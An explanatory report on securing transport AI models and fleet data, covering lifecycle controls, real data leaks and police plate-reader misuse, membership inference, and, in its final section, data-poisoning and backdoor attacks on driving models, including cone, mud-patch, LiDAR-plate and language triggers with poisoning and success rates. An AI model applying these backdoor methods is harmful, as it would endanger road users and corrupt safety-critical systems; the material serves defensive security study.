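# Securing AI Models and Data in Transport Systems Against Unauthorised Access and Misuse

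## What transport AI is made of and who might attack it

Transport AI is software that uses trained models to drive vehicles, inspect track, forecast congestion or advise staff. The core of each model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture, the layout of calculations that uses them, can run the model. A transport AI system also includes the data used to train the model and the deployment pipeline, the systems that build, test, approve, sign and deliver the model to where it runs. Securing these parts mostly means protecting their secrecy, so that only authorised people can read or copy them, and their integrity, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

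### Where the models run

Driverless taxis are the most familiar case. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). The model that steers each car runs on an on-board computer, because waiting for a distant server could make the car brake too late.

Some trains also run AI models on board. Hitachi (2025) describes HMAX, a platform for managing trains, signalling and infrastructure, which can analyse sensor data as it comes in, either on the train or beside the track. Processing the data at a maintenance site instead could take up to ten days. RailAdvent's *Nvidia and Hitachi Rail work together in world first* (2025) shows an HMAX-fitted train on the Copenhagen Metro.

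The clearest recent example of AI in aviation is SMART, a ground-based tool for planning air traffic, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using on a limited basis around Washington in September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. It does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the agency had expanded an AI-powered air traffic system nationwide by November.

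Road traffic management works in a similar way. The British Department for Transport's *Transport Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) describes a "digital twin" in Tees Valley, a simulated copy of the transport network that looks up to 60 minutes ahead and identifies buses likely to run late. Both this and SMART pool data from a whole network, which suggests they run on central servers rather than on any one bus or aircraft. The plan covers shipping in less detail. It lists autonomous surface ships among the fields that have drawn large private investment, while standards for automated craft at sea were still in development. Such a ship would need its navigation model on board, since a link to shore can fail.

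The location matters a good deal for security. A model in a data centre stays behind its operator's doors, while a model on board goes wherever the vehicle goes, including to people the developer has never met. (The developer is whoever trains the model, whether a manufacturer, a supplier or a transport operator.)

### The life of a driving model

A driving model is the best example because road vehicles have the best-documented development process. The description below combines several published accounts, and no single company necessarily does everything in it.

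Building transport AI begins with fleet data, the camera, sensor, location and driving records that vehicles in service send back. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which vehicles mainly record informative events, such as emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters. The on-board computer filters out poor and redundant material, compresses the rest, removes some identifying detail and uploads the recordings in order of priority.

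Encryption protects these records in transit by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read them. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes a system that retrains vehicle vision models, including one on an autonomous shuttle, and encrypts the data both in transit and in storage, as most cloud platforms can.

A model learns little from raw recordings until they are labelled to show where the pedestrians and lanes are. Human labelling is accurate but expensive, and automatic labelling works at scale but introduces errors, so Xu and colleagues recommend human labelling for rare or dangerous scenes and automatic labelling for routine ones. Waymo uses automatic labellers in a cycle that runs across exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). *AdaptAV* automates the whole retraining process, using a large, accurate model in the cloud to supply the correct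 answers for the small one in the vehicle. Automation also increases the damage an attacker can do, because corrupting the labelling program can spoil everything that passes through it, rather than just the batch handled by one human labeller.

Developers also need to know which data went into each model. Xu and colleagues want every candidate model linked to a specific version of its data and settings. Developers can check that link with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel in a recording changes its hash. Developers can therefore use the hash to check whether the file has changed, but not whether the original recording was genuine.

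Training then produces the weights, often more than one set. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their performance. Only the student goes into the vehicle, so a thief who takes apart a car can get the student at most, while a thief inside the developer's network might reach the teacher. The student is still valuable, and because Waymo designs its on-board architecture to mirror that of the larger model, a stolen student would probably reveal something about the teacher too.

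Before release, Waymo tests its driving model in a simulator, and a separate model, the Critic, grades its behaviour. The simulator, the Critic and the driving model all derive from one foundation model. This is efficient, but tampering with that foundation model could affect both the driving model and the Critic that grades it. Waymo also puts a separate validation layer in the car, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. The company built this layer for safety, but it would also catch some of the unsafe paths a corrupted model might plan.

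Some developers use models from outside sources, which gives attackers another way in. *SecMLOps* (2026) analyses threats to a pedestrian-detection system and finds that an attacker who impersonates an outside source could get the developer to adopt a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Once a model passes its tests, the developer signs it. A digital signature combines the hash of the file with a private key that only the signer holds. Each vehicle carries the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against a hash it computes from the file. If they match, the holder of the private key approved this file and nobody has altered it since. The private key is therefore more useful to an attacker than almost any single file. Careful developers keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the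 signing internally and never releases the key. However, a model can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor that nobody noticed before it was signed.

New models should be installed gradually. Xu and colleagues describe sending a new model to a limited fleet or region, watching the safety measurements, widening the release in phases and switching back to the previous version if performance drops. In the vehicle, secure boot checks software each time the computer starts. A small program fixed in the chip verifies the next piece of software before running it, that piece verifies the one after, and so on. If the design checks the programs but loads the model's weights later as ordinary data, an altered model can run even though the startup checks passed.

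The model then runs for years, and storage encryption does little to protect it while it runs, because the processor has to work on unencrypted numbers. A trusted execution environment reduces this exposure. It is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates so that other software on the machine cannot read or change what runs there. For vehicle data in the cloud, *AdaptAV* suggests a similar technology called "confidential" virtual machines. These keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only while the processor is using it, so that neither other customers nor the cloud provider can access it.

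When an owner sells or scraps a vehicle, its computer may still hold model weights, keys and recordings. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) compared existing security frameworks and found that most omit decommissioning. The paper is about language models, but a car in a scrapyard is easier to get at than a retired server. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, general guidance from the American research organisation RAND, lists decommissioning under both design and operation. That seems right, since developers have to build in a way to erase the computer from the start.

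| Stage | Asset | Who can reach it | If secrecy fails | If integrity fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Fleet data | Owner, operator, developer's data staff, cloud host | Outsiders learn where people go and whom the cameras saw | False examples enter training |
| Labelling | Labels and selected clips | Labelling staff, contractors, maintainers of labelling programs | Recordings leak through a contractor | The model learns to misread objects |
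| Training and testing | Weights, training code, test results | Engineers, cloud host, outside model suppliers | A rival can run or copy the model | A faulty or backdoored model passes |
| Signing and release | Private key, approved model | Release staff, build servers | A key thief can approve any file | Vehicles install a substitute |
| Service | On-board weights, keys, recordings | Owner, workshop, thief, anyone with a network route in | One vehicle gives up the fleet's model | The vehicle drives on altered weights |
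| Resale or scrapping | Whatever remains on the computer | Buyer, dismantler, parts dealer | Recordings and weights pass to strangers | A doctored computer ends up in another vehicle |

### Who might attack, and from where

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish attackers with physical access, remote access and privileged access, which is the ability to change stored data, weights or software. They do not assume that one attacker has all three. It helps to classify particular people the same way, by the access they start with.

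- An employee of the developer starts with privileged access to some part of the pipeline, and knows where the valuable files are.
- A supplier reaches whatever passes through its hands. For a labelling firm that means recordings; for a chip maker it may mean the foundations of secure boot.
- A vehicle owner has the computer itself, with unlimited time and nobody watching. A workshop, a renter or a car thief has the same access for a shorter period.
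- A criminal usually starts outside and works inward. Gupta and Passerone list phishing, malware and badly protected storage among the usual routes to stolen data.
- A competitor can buy the vehicle legally, or recruit someone who has worked on the model. It also has the engineers to make use of what it gets, which many criminals do not.
- A state can attempt any of these and can afford to be patient. It may also have legal power over a supplier in its territory. Its interest could be in disruption or in people's movements rather than in the model as a product.

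Attackers can gain access they did not start with. A criminal who steals an engineer's password has practically the same access as that engineer, and a competitor who buys a car has the same access as any other owner.

Unauthorised access means reaching a model or data without permission, while misuse means using permitted access for a purpose it wasn't granted for, as when an engineer entitled to review crash recordings looks up a neighbour's car. Encryption does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the system decrypts the file for the engineer. Batzolis and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, noting that users with valid credentials can abuse a system in ways outsiders cannot, and that stopping them takes different controls. In transport, the main controls against misuse are least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access a task needs and only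 for as long as the task lasts, and logs that record who opened what.

Vehicle owners are entitled to possess the computer but usually not to copy the model inside it. Some will try to copy it anyway, so a defence cannot treat owners purely as customers, but it will obstruct legitimate repairs if it treats them purely as intruders.

Some attacks require no access to the system. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing the recognition model to read it as 80 km/h. Stickers, projected images and false laser returns can have similar effects. These attacks are a serious problem, but they differ from theft or tampering because they leave the model unchanged, so its hashes and signatures remain valid. Gupta and Passerone therefore treat a system's inputs as a separate target from its data and its model. Theft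 can still aid these attacks, since someone with a stolen copy of the model can test them in private before trying them on a road.

### What sets transport apart

Much of the above would also apply to a bank's fraud detector. Unlike a bank, though, a car maker in effect gives each customer a computer with the AI model inside. An owner who ruins one unit while trying to open it can buy another from a breaker's yard.

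The hardware also stays in use for years. Greek Reporter's *Greece Has the Oldest Car Fleet in Europe* (2026) cites manufacturers' figures that give an average car age of 12.7 years in the European Union and 17.8 in Greece. These are averages for cars still on the road, so many are older. A developer can replace a model's weights with a software update but cannot change the start-up code fixed in the chip, so a mistake in that code may last as long as the vehicle.

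One model typically serves a whole fleet. An attacker who extracts the weights from one car therefore has the weights used in every car with the same version, and one who gets a malicious model through the release process can reach thousands of vehicles at once. Gradual release limits the second danger if the harm shows up while only a few vehicles have the model. A backdoor may cause no harm until its trigger appears, which could be after the model has reached the whole fleet.

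Security fixes can be slow as well. The British Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) notes that new, upgraded or renewed rail vehicles and infrastructure need authorisation before they can be used on the main line. There are good safety reasons for this, but where a security fix counts as an upgrade, it may have to wait for approval while the system remains vulnerable.

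Finally, errors can injure people, and how quickly depends on who or what checks the model's output. FAA staff can catch a bad recommendation from SMART before it takes effect, but a driverless car's validation layer has perhaps a second to catch a bad steering decision. The risk of injury also affects how defences are designed. An office computer that detects tampering can simply shut down, but a car at motorway speed or a ship in a narrow channel must first reach a safe state using whatever software it can still rely on.

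## Exposure and misuse of fleet and traffic data

More people and organisations probably handle fleet data than any other part of a transport AI system, and it has a long public record of leaks and misuse. Some cases involve training data, which here means recordings a developer collected to teach a model. Others involve operational data, such as the location history used by a car's phone app or the records of roadside cameras. Companies collect operational data to run a service, but they can also train models on it later, and a leak harms the same people either way.

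### From the road to the training set

According to techyes' *Amazon van driver surveillance camera footage leak reddit*, the cameras in Amazon's delivery vans record continuously on the device. Clips are usually uploaded when software detects a safety problem or a chance to improve maps and routing, but Amazon, the delivery contractor or the driver can also request an upload. Most footage therefore never leaves the van. The uploaded clips are the eventful ones, and some appeared on Reddit in 2023, including one of a customer's dog attacking a man.

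Once a clip reaches the developer's cloud storage, a reviewer or a program decides whether it is useful. A labeller then marks the objects in it, and an engineer may open it again months later to find out why the model misread the scene. Each step tends to leave a copy. There may be copies on the vehicle, in cloud storage, in the backup, on the labelling firm's platform, in the finished dataset and on the engineer's own machine, plus any screenshots. Deleting the original does not delete the others, so a developer who promises to delete someone's footage needs a list of where the copies went.

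Companies often send footage to outside workers for labelling. Flock, an American firm that sells AI number-plate cameras to police, hires workers in the Philippines through the freelancing site Upwork to classify footage of people and vehicles in the United States. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* draws on training materials and a panel tracking the labellers' work, which Flock had accidentally left open on the internet. The leak exposed information about the training data, not the whole dataset, and it isn't evidence that any labeller misused the footage.

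The more serious recent breaches at labelling firms come from outside transport. Lagonsin (2026), in *Sama credential leaks raise fears over Meta glasses data*, reports that researchers found login details linked to Sama, a firm said to review video from Meta's smart glasses, circulating in underground channels, though this doesn't prove that anyone used them. A breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to large AI companies, did expose contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions. Screenshots of a labeller's computer can also include the client's data, so a car maker that hires such a firm takes on the same risk.

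### Camera footage

The best-known case of people misusing training footage they had permission to see is at Tesla, where labellers work on images from customers' cars. Fortune (2023), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that between 2019 and 2022 some workers privately shared sensitive images with one another, including views inside garages and a video of a naked man approaching a car. Another video, of a car hitting a child on a bicycle, spread "like wildfire" through an office in San Mateo, according to the Latin Times. Some posts reached two people and others hundreds. Tesla's privacy notice said the recordings "remain anonymous", but seven former workers told Reuters that a program they used could show where a recording came from.

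The evidence is enough to show that Tesla staff shared sensitive customer images, but not how common this was. Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees, and Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* notes that just over a dozen agreed to answer questions, all anonymously. An owner filed a proposed class action the day after the Reuters report, and US senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to ask why Tesla's policies and technical measures had failed to prevent the sharing. Encryption would not have prevented it, since the workers were entitled to open the clips.

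An outside hacker breached Nexar in 2025. Nexar makes dashcams and sells businesses access to blurred images from its customers' cars. Every camera contained a key for uploading recordings to the company's cloud storage, but anyone who extracted the key could also use it to read other customers' recordings. CyberMaterial puts the exposed footage at more than 130 terabytes. The hacker claimed the breach took only two hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked*. The clips showed people's faces clearly, including one of a parent soothing a baby.

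Nexar fixed the flaw after journalists contacted it. The hacker also found a list of organisations, including Waymo and Lyft, that may have dealt with Nexar's data business. The list doesn't show that either company trained a model on the exposed clips. Still, the case is close to a training-data leak because Nexar turned the recordings into a data product, although drivers bought the cameras to have evidence after an accident.

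### Location records

Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, left several terabytes of operational data from about 800,000 electric cars in Amazon cloud storage that outsiders could open. The data included contact details, battery levels and the places where drivers switched their cars on and off. For about 460,000 cars it included precise locations, which PPC Land describes as accurate to 10 centimetres for Volkswagen and Seat models. An anonymous hacker tipped off the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, which told the company. Electrek (2024) reports that the storage had been open for months, that Cariad had closed it, and that there was no evidence that anyone else had got in.

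Motor1 reports that Cariad called the cause a "misconfiguration" and said it does not combine the data into profiles of individuals. That describes Cariad's own conduct and doesn't limit what someone who stole the data could do with it. *Der Spiegel*, the German magazine that broke the story, worked with hackers to track a member of the German parliament's defence committee to his father's retirement home and to a barracks. Records like these could readily be used to train a model that predicts range or charging demand.

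*Hacking Subaru* describes how Curry and another security researcher, Shubham Shah, got into a website for Subaru employees in November 2024. The password reset page accepted any valid employee email address without asking for a confirmation code. The site then requested a second login check, but this was only an overlay in the browser, and the site worked normally once they removed it. They could then look up almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan by surname and postcode or by number plate, unlock it, and download a year of its locations, accurate to within five metres. The history of Curry's mother's car contained about 1,600 points.

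Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report. In his account, published in January 2025, Curry says nobody exploited it maliciously. He was more worried about what legitimate employees could see. A junior employee in one state could look up a driver in another without raising an alarm, because such lookups were part of the job. Closing the reset page blocked outsiders but did not by itself narrow employees' access.

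### Number-plate searches

Police misuse of number-plate cameras shows the risk of giving many people access to vehicle location data. The cameras use AI to read passing plates and store each sighting with its time and place. An officer using Flock's system can type in a plate and see where the car has been, without a warrant. Flock has 140,000 active users and more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion scans a month.

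A Washington Post investigation found that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it. In 26 of these cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a Georgia police chief who looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Police arrested him, but he died before trial. Other officers lost their jobs, and a former deputy in California received six years in prison for a stalking campaign that included searches of Flock plate-reader data.

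In September 2026, five Indianapolis police officers faced accusations of misusing Flock licence plate readers, and their chief said the conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory (Parks, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*). By the autumn, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) listed 279 incidents. That total includes camera errors and wrongful stops, so it does not show how many officers misused searches. The Institute for Justice, which keeps the database, is a civil liberties law firm that is suing over such cameras.

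The individual cases are more useful than the total because they show which controls failed. One Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. An officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching while on leave and again while suspended. In Norfolk, Virginia, the stated reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches was "cj", "stolen" or "inv", and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. The system logged the searches, but in Florida it was reporters who read the logs and spotted a deputy's 300 alleged searches for a woman he wanted to date.

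Police departments have also accidentally released unredacted Flock search logs containing more than 2.3 million plates, according to OECD's *Flock AI Surveillance Data Leak Exposes Millions, Triggers Privacy Backlash* (2026). All of this is operational data, but Flock also retrains its plate-reading models weekly and pays contractors to label footage, so there is little separation between road surveillance and model training.

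### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names does little to protect records of repeated journeys. In an invented town with 100,000 cars, a developer deletes names, plates and account numbers and gives each car a random code. Car 4821 spends most nights on a street where 20 cars park, and most working days at a hospital where one driver in 200 works. Among the other 19 cars, the expected number that also go to the hospital is 19 ÷ 200, or about 0.1. The pattern therefore almost certainly fits only one car, and any neighbour or colleague who sees the data can tell whose it is and learn everywhere else it went.

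If the developer now blurs each location to a square containing 2,000 cars, about 2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 of them go to the hospital, so the driver is hidden in a small group. If the driver also attends an evening class on Tuesdays, as one driver in 100 does, the expected number falls to 0.1 again. People tend to live near their work, so the real groups would be somewhat larger, but another habit or two would offset that. Deleting the code as well gives limited extra protection, because each journey starts where the last one ended and a program can join them up.

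Real movements are at least as distinctive. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 finding that four points in space and time are enough to single out 95% of people. The Volkswagen data contained far more than four points for the politician.

### What a trained model can reveal

Deleting the recordings after training doesn't entirely remove the risk, because a model can retain traces of them. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. It works because models tend to perform slightly better on examples they were trained on. The attacker runs a candidate record through the model and checks how confident or accurate the output is. Gupta and Passerone explain that attackers usually learn which scores indicate membership by training "shadow" models of their own on records they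 have chosen, so they know which records were used in training.

A membership inference attack can confirm that a particular journey or scene was used to train a model. The attacker must already have the record in question, or something close to it, so the danger is narrower than that of an open storage bucket. Confirmation could show where a person had been, or help owners prove that a developer had used their footage without permission.

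Bouras and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which real journeys had been used to train four models that generate artificial journeys for traffic research. The attacker had full access to each model's weights. They measured success by the chance that the attack scores a training journey higher than one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MoveSim scored 0.70, which is a clear leak. The other three models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, and two of those had trained on taxi journeys in Chengdu. These three scores are only partly reassuring, because the researchers ran one kind of attack on each model and a better one might succeed.

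Models that control machines may leak more about their training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, which is close to what a driving model does. They fine-tuned each model on half of a set of demonstrations, then used two attacks that did not need the model's weights to infer which demonstrations it had been trained on. The first compared the model's chosen movement with the recorded one, and scored about 0.92 for single steps on a model called OpenVLA. The second judged how smooth the model's movements were over a whole demonstration, and scored above 0.99.

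I̶t̶ would be a mistake to carry those numbers straight over to cars.

The robot models were trained many times on small datasets, which encourages memorising. A driving model trained on data from a huge fleet processes each ordinary clip far less often, so it probably leaks less about those clips. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred rare crashes would be more like the robot models.

An attack's reliability also depends on the share of candidates that were in the training data, which was about half in the robot tests. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen steps, the best attack on OpenVLA using only the model's movements caught about 71% of the steps that were in the training data. If an attacker had 10,000 clips, of which 100 were in the training data, the same attack would find 71 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so most of the clips it flagged would be false positives. Researchers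 therefore prefer to measure how many records an attack finds while producing very few false positives. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also links this measure to the standard in European data protection law.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, also dispute the alarming figures. They retested a leading attack on several datasets, including one of traffic signs, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were in the training data. Ordinary techniques that stop a model from memorising its examples weakened the attack considerably. They also made the models more accurate, so developers have good reason to use them anyway. The records the attack flagged most confidently changed a good deal from one training run to the next. However, some safety work can increase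 the risk. Gupta and Passerone note that training a model to resist misleading images makes it more vulnerable to membership inference.

Differential privacy is the one defence with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, ε limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When ε is near zero, training would be almost equally likely to produce the same model without the record. Developers achieve this by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise, but they want to keep the influence of some examples, such as rare crashes. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one journey, a commuter with 400 journeys in the data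 gets much weaker protection than ε suggests. Protecting all of a driver's journeys together is safer, but Bouras and colleagues note that it reduces the model's usefulness the most.

### Controls and what they cost the developer

Every control runs into difficulty because the events a developer most needs are often the most private. Staff should never have shared the clip of the child on the bicycle around an office, but driving models have to learn from scenes like it.

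Filtering data on the vehicle is the strongest control for everything else, because nobody can leak a recording that the developer never received. However, the developer then receives only the kinds of events someone thought to look for. For example, a cyclist swerving around a car may not trigger an upload if the car never brakes. Uploading a small random sample as well would catch some of these events, with a modest loss of privacy.

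Blurring faces and number plates gives little protection unless it happens before footage is stored. Nexar sold blurred images but kept the clear ones, which the hacker obtained. Blurring also removes information that a driving model can use, such as the direction of a pedestrian's face, which can suggest whether she has seen the car. A sensible compromise is to blur by default and keep a small, closely guarded set of clear clips for driving models. Blurring faces and plates still leaves other details visible, such as the house behind a person.

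Pseudonyms, the random codes in the example above, protect privacy better if they change with every journey and the vehicle deletes the first and last few hundred metres of each trip. Training rarely requires knowing that two clips came from the same car, though an engineer tracing a faulty camera would need to know. Trimming trips removes footage of driveways and quiet residential streets, which the developer would have to record separately with permission. Changing the pseudonyms may also leave the developer unable to find an owner's recordings when the owner asks for their deletion.

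If Subaru had kept only seven days of location data, the researchers would have found a week of journeys rather than a year. In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Its chief executive, Langley (2026), says in the announcement, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. But existing customers keep their current periods, so the change may have little effect on cameras already in use. Developers need to keep recordings of rare events for longer than a week, but they can keep a twenty-second clip for years and delete the surrounding route data.

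Using separate keys limits how much data a thief can access with one stolen key. Each Nexar camera needed only its own key, which would let it upload data but not read it. If the developer encrypts each dataset under a different key, a labelling firm's key decrypts only the clips the firm is working on. However, engineers looking for rare events want to search every dataset at once, and the service that holds all the keys for them then needs the most protection.

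None of this stops misuse by people who have permission to view the data. Preventing that requires least privilege, with access tied to a stated purpose. For example, a labeller gets one batch of clips without locations, cannot download them, and loses access when the batch is done. The plate-reader cases show how easily the stated purpose can become a formality. A Wisconsin officer labelled his searches as "welfare" checks when he was allegedly checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. A stated purpose is only useful if the system checks it against something the user can't invent, such as an open case or an assigned labelling task.

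By the end of 2026, Flock will require case codes for all police searches except emergency ones, which will each be sent to an administrator. It will also lock out users whose searches look abnormal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Flock has declined to share its criteria for abnormal searches, which makes them harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to judge. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the changes "window dressing", partly because understaffed departments would still be auditing themselves. That criticism seems right for the Georgia case, where the man making the searches ran the department. A car maker has the same problem if only the labelling team's manager reads the team's access logs.

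## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Someone who can change the recordings a model is trained on, or add new ones, can make the model misbehave. This is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, which the developer should notice in testing. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger is present, such as a particular object beside the road. It is harder to notice because the developer's tests probably don't include the trigger.

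### How a few altered examples change a model

Training adjusts a model's weights to make its total error across all the examples as small as possible. The training program can't tell which examples an attacker has altered, so it reduces the error on those too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, write this as an average over both kinds of example. In simplified form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

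(1/N) · [ Σ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ L(f_θ(x′), y*) ]

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the altered ones. N is the total number of examples, f_θ(x) is the model's output for a recording x, and L measures how far that output is from the label. Each clean recording has its correct label y, and each recording x′ that contains the trigger has the label y*, which is the answer the attacker wants.

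A model can usually make both sums small. The trigger never appears in the clean examples, so learning to respond to it reduces the model's accuracy on them very little. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 50 of them altered. Partway through training, the model's error is 0.1 on each clean image and 4 on each altered one. The clean images contribute 9,950 × 0.1 = 995 to the total error, and the altered ones contribute 50 × 4 = 200. The altered images are only 0.5% of the dataset but account for about a sixth of the error. Because all 50 share the same trigger, the model can remove most of that error by learning one simple rule.

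The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, here 0.5%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test data without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test cases with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker wants a low poisoning rate, a high attack success rate, and little change in clean accuracy.

### From stop signs to lane markings

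Research on backdoors largely began with BadNets (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a traffic-sign reader that worked normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. They added the sticker to training images and changed the labels. Anyone who checked those images would easily notice the wrong labels, so later researchers have looked for attacks that would pass such a check.

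*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor tested on real vehicles. The assumed attacker is a data vendor or labelling firm that can slip in a small share of bad examples but doesn't know what kind of model the developer will train. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. With less than 3% of the data altered, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset. In tests of poisoned models on two unmanned vehicles with off-the-shelf driving software, a vehicle crossed its lane and hit a roadside bush. The experiment shows that poisoned training data can affect a vehicle's steering, but not what would happen in a commercial car with a separate validation layer like Waymo's, which might reject the path.

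*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that assumes greater access, in which the attacker has the training set and knows which model the developer will use. The researchers altered 10% of the images, adding a small patch of mud or a traffic cone that blended into the scene. On a dataset of busy city streets, the accuracy of one model, LaneATT, on clean images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%, while the attack succeeded 76% of the time on average. A plain white square in the corner of the image, in the style of BadNets, succeeded 47% of the time. On an easier motorway dataset, the new attack succeeded 91% of the time.

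Liao and colleagues also took 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. The attack worked on 57% of them, compared with 74% on the original dataset, so it was weaker outside the data it was designed on, but not harmless. They didn't drive a vehicle with the poisoned model.

### Laser sensors and 3D detection

Many driverless vehicles also use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and gives the model a cloud of points instead of a picture. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who poisons a public LiDAR dataset, including its labels, and waits for developers to train on it. The trigger is a small plate on a car's rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The poisoned models either shrink the box they draw around the car or miss the car.

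The researchers altered 15% of the training data and tested the models on about 500 recordings made outdoors with a real sensor and a real plate. The shrinking attack's success rate ranged from 90% to 96% across four models. With only 5% of the data altered, the rate fell to 70% for one model and 65% for another. The highest rate, 96%, came from a model that combines LiDAR with a camera, even though the researchers had not altered its camera images during training. Adding a second sensor to the same model therefore does not provide an independent check, because the model can learn to rely on the poisoned sensor data.

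These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones for lanes. Chaturvedi and colleagues measure how much the shrinking attack reduces the size of the boxes, while Liao and colleagues count the points on shifted lanes that end up where the attacker wanted them.

*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attack that needs far less access. The attacker only has to leave an object on or near cars where data-collection vehicles drive past, and never touches the dataset or its labels. The vehicles record the object, and labellers correctly mark each car as a car. The model then learns to treat the object's dense cluster of laser points as a sign of a car. If a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the object, the model may report a car instead.

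Parsons and Li altered 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%), and one model then misclassified pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger as cars 73% of the time. However, they did all of this by adding points to existing recordings, and nobody has yet built a physical trigger and driven past it. They also trained a control model using a random cluster of points instead of the designed one. The control model reported a car in 42% of cases and missed the pedestrian or cyclist in the rest, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the backdoor and how much from a dense cluster of points that might confuse a detector anyway.

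The poisoned model also scored about six points lower than the original on clean data. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra round of training, since the control model lost nearly eight points. They are probably right, but a developer who saw one that large would have reason to investigate.

### Models that predict or explain

Newer driving systems often include a "world model", which predicts the next camera frames. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a world model with short clips in which an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appears in the first four frames and is missing from the next four. The later frames were the original recording, so they looked normal. After training on data in which 5% of clips had this change, the model predicted a clear road in 92.5% of cases where the input showed such a rider.

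A second model, which Shuai and colleagues had trained only on clean driving data, used these predictions to choose the vehicle's path. In 86% of the test cases, the rider vanished from the prediction and the second model kept going when it should have slowed down. Training a later model on clean data therefore doesn't correct a fault in an earlier one. The researchers worked with recorded data and did not test a vehicle.

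Other systems combine vision with language to answer questions about a scene and explain their decisions. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that combined graffiti on a building with a question in Chinese instead of English. They altered between 2.5% and 10% of the data, and the attack succeeded on average 87% of the time on a smaller model and 90% on a larger one. Most measures of normal performance rose slightly, so a developer watching for a drop would have seen nothing wrong. However, the attack is less practical because it requires a question in a particular language, so the attacker would have to influence what someone asks the car as well as what its cameras capture.

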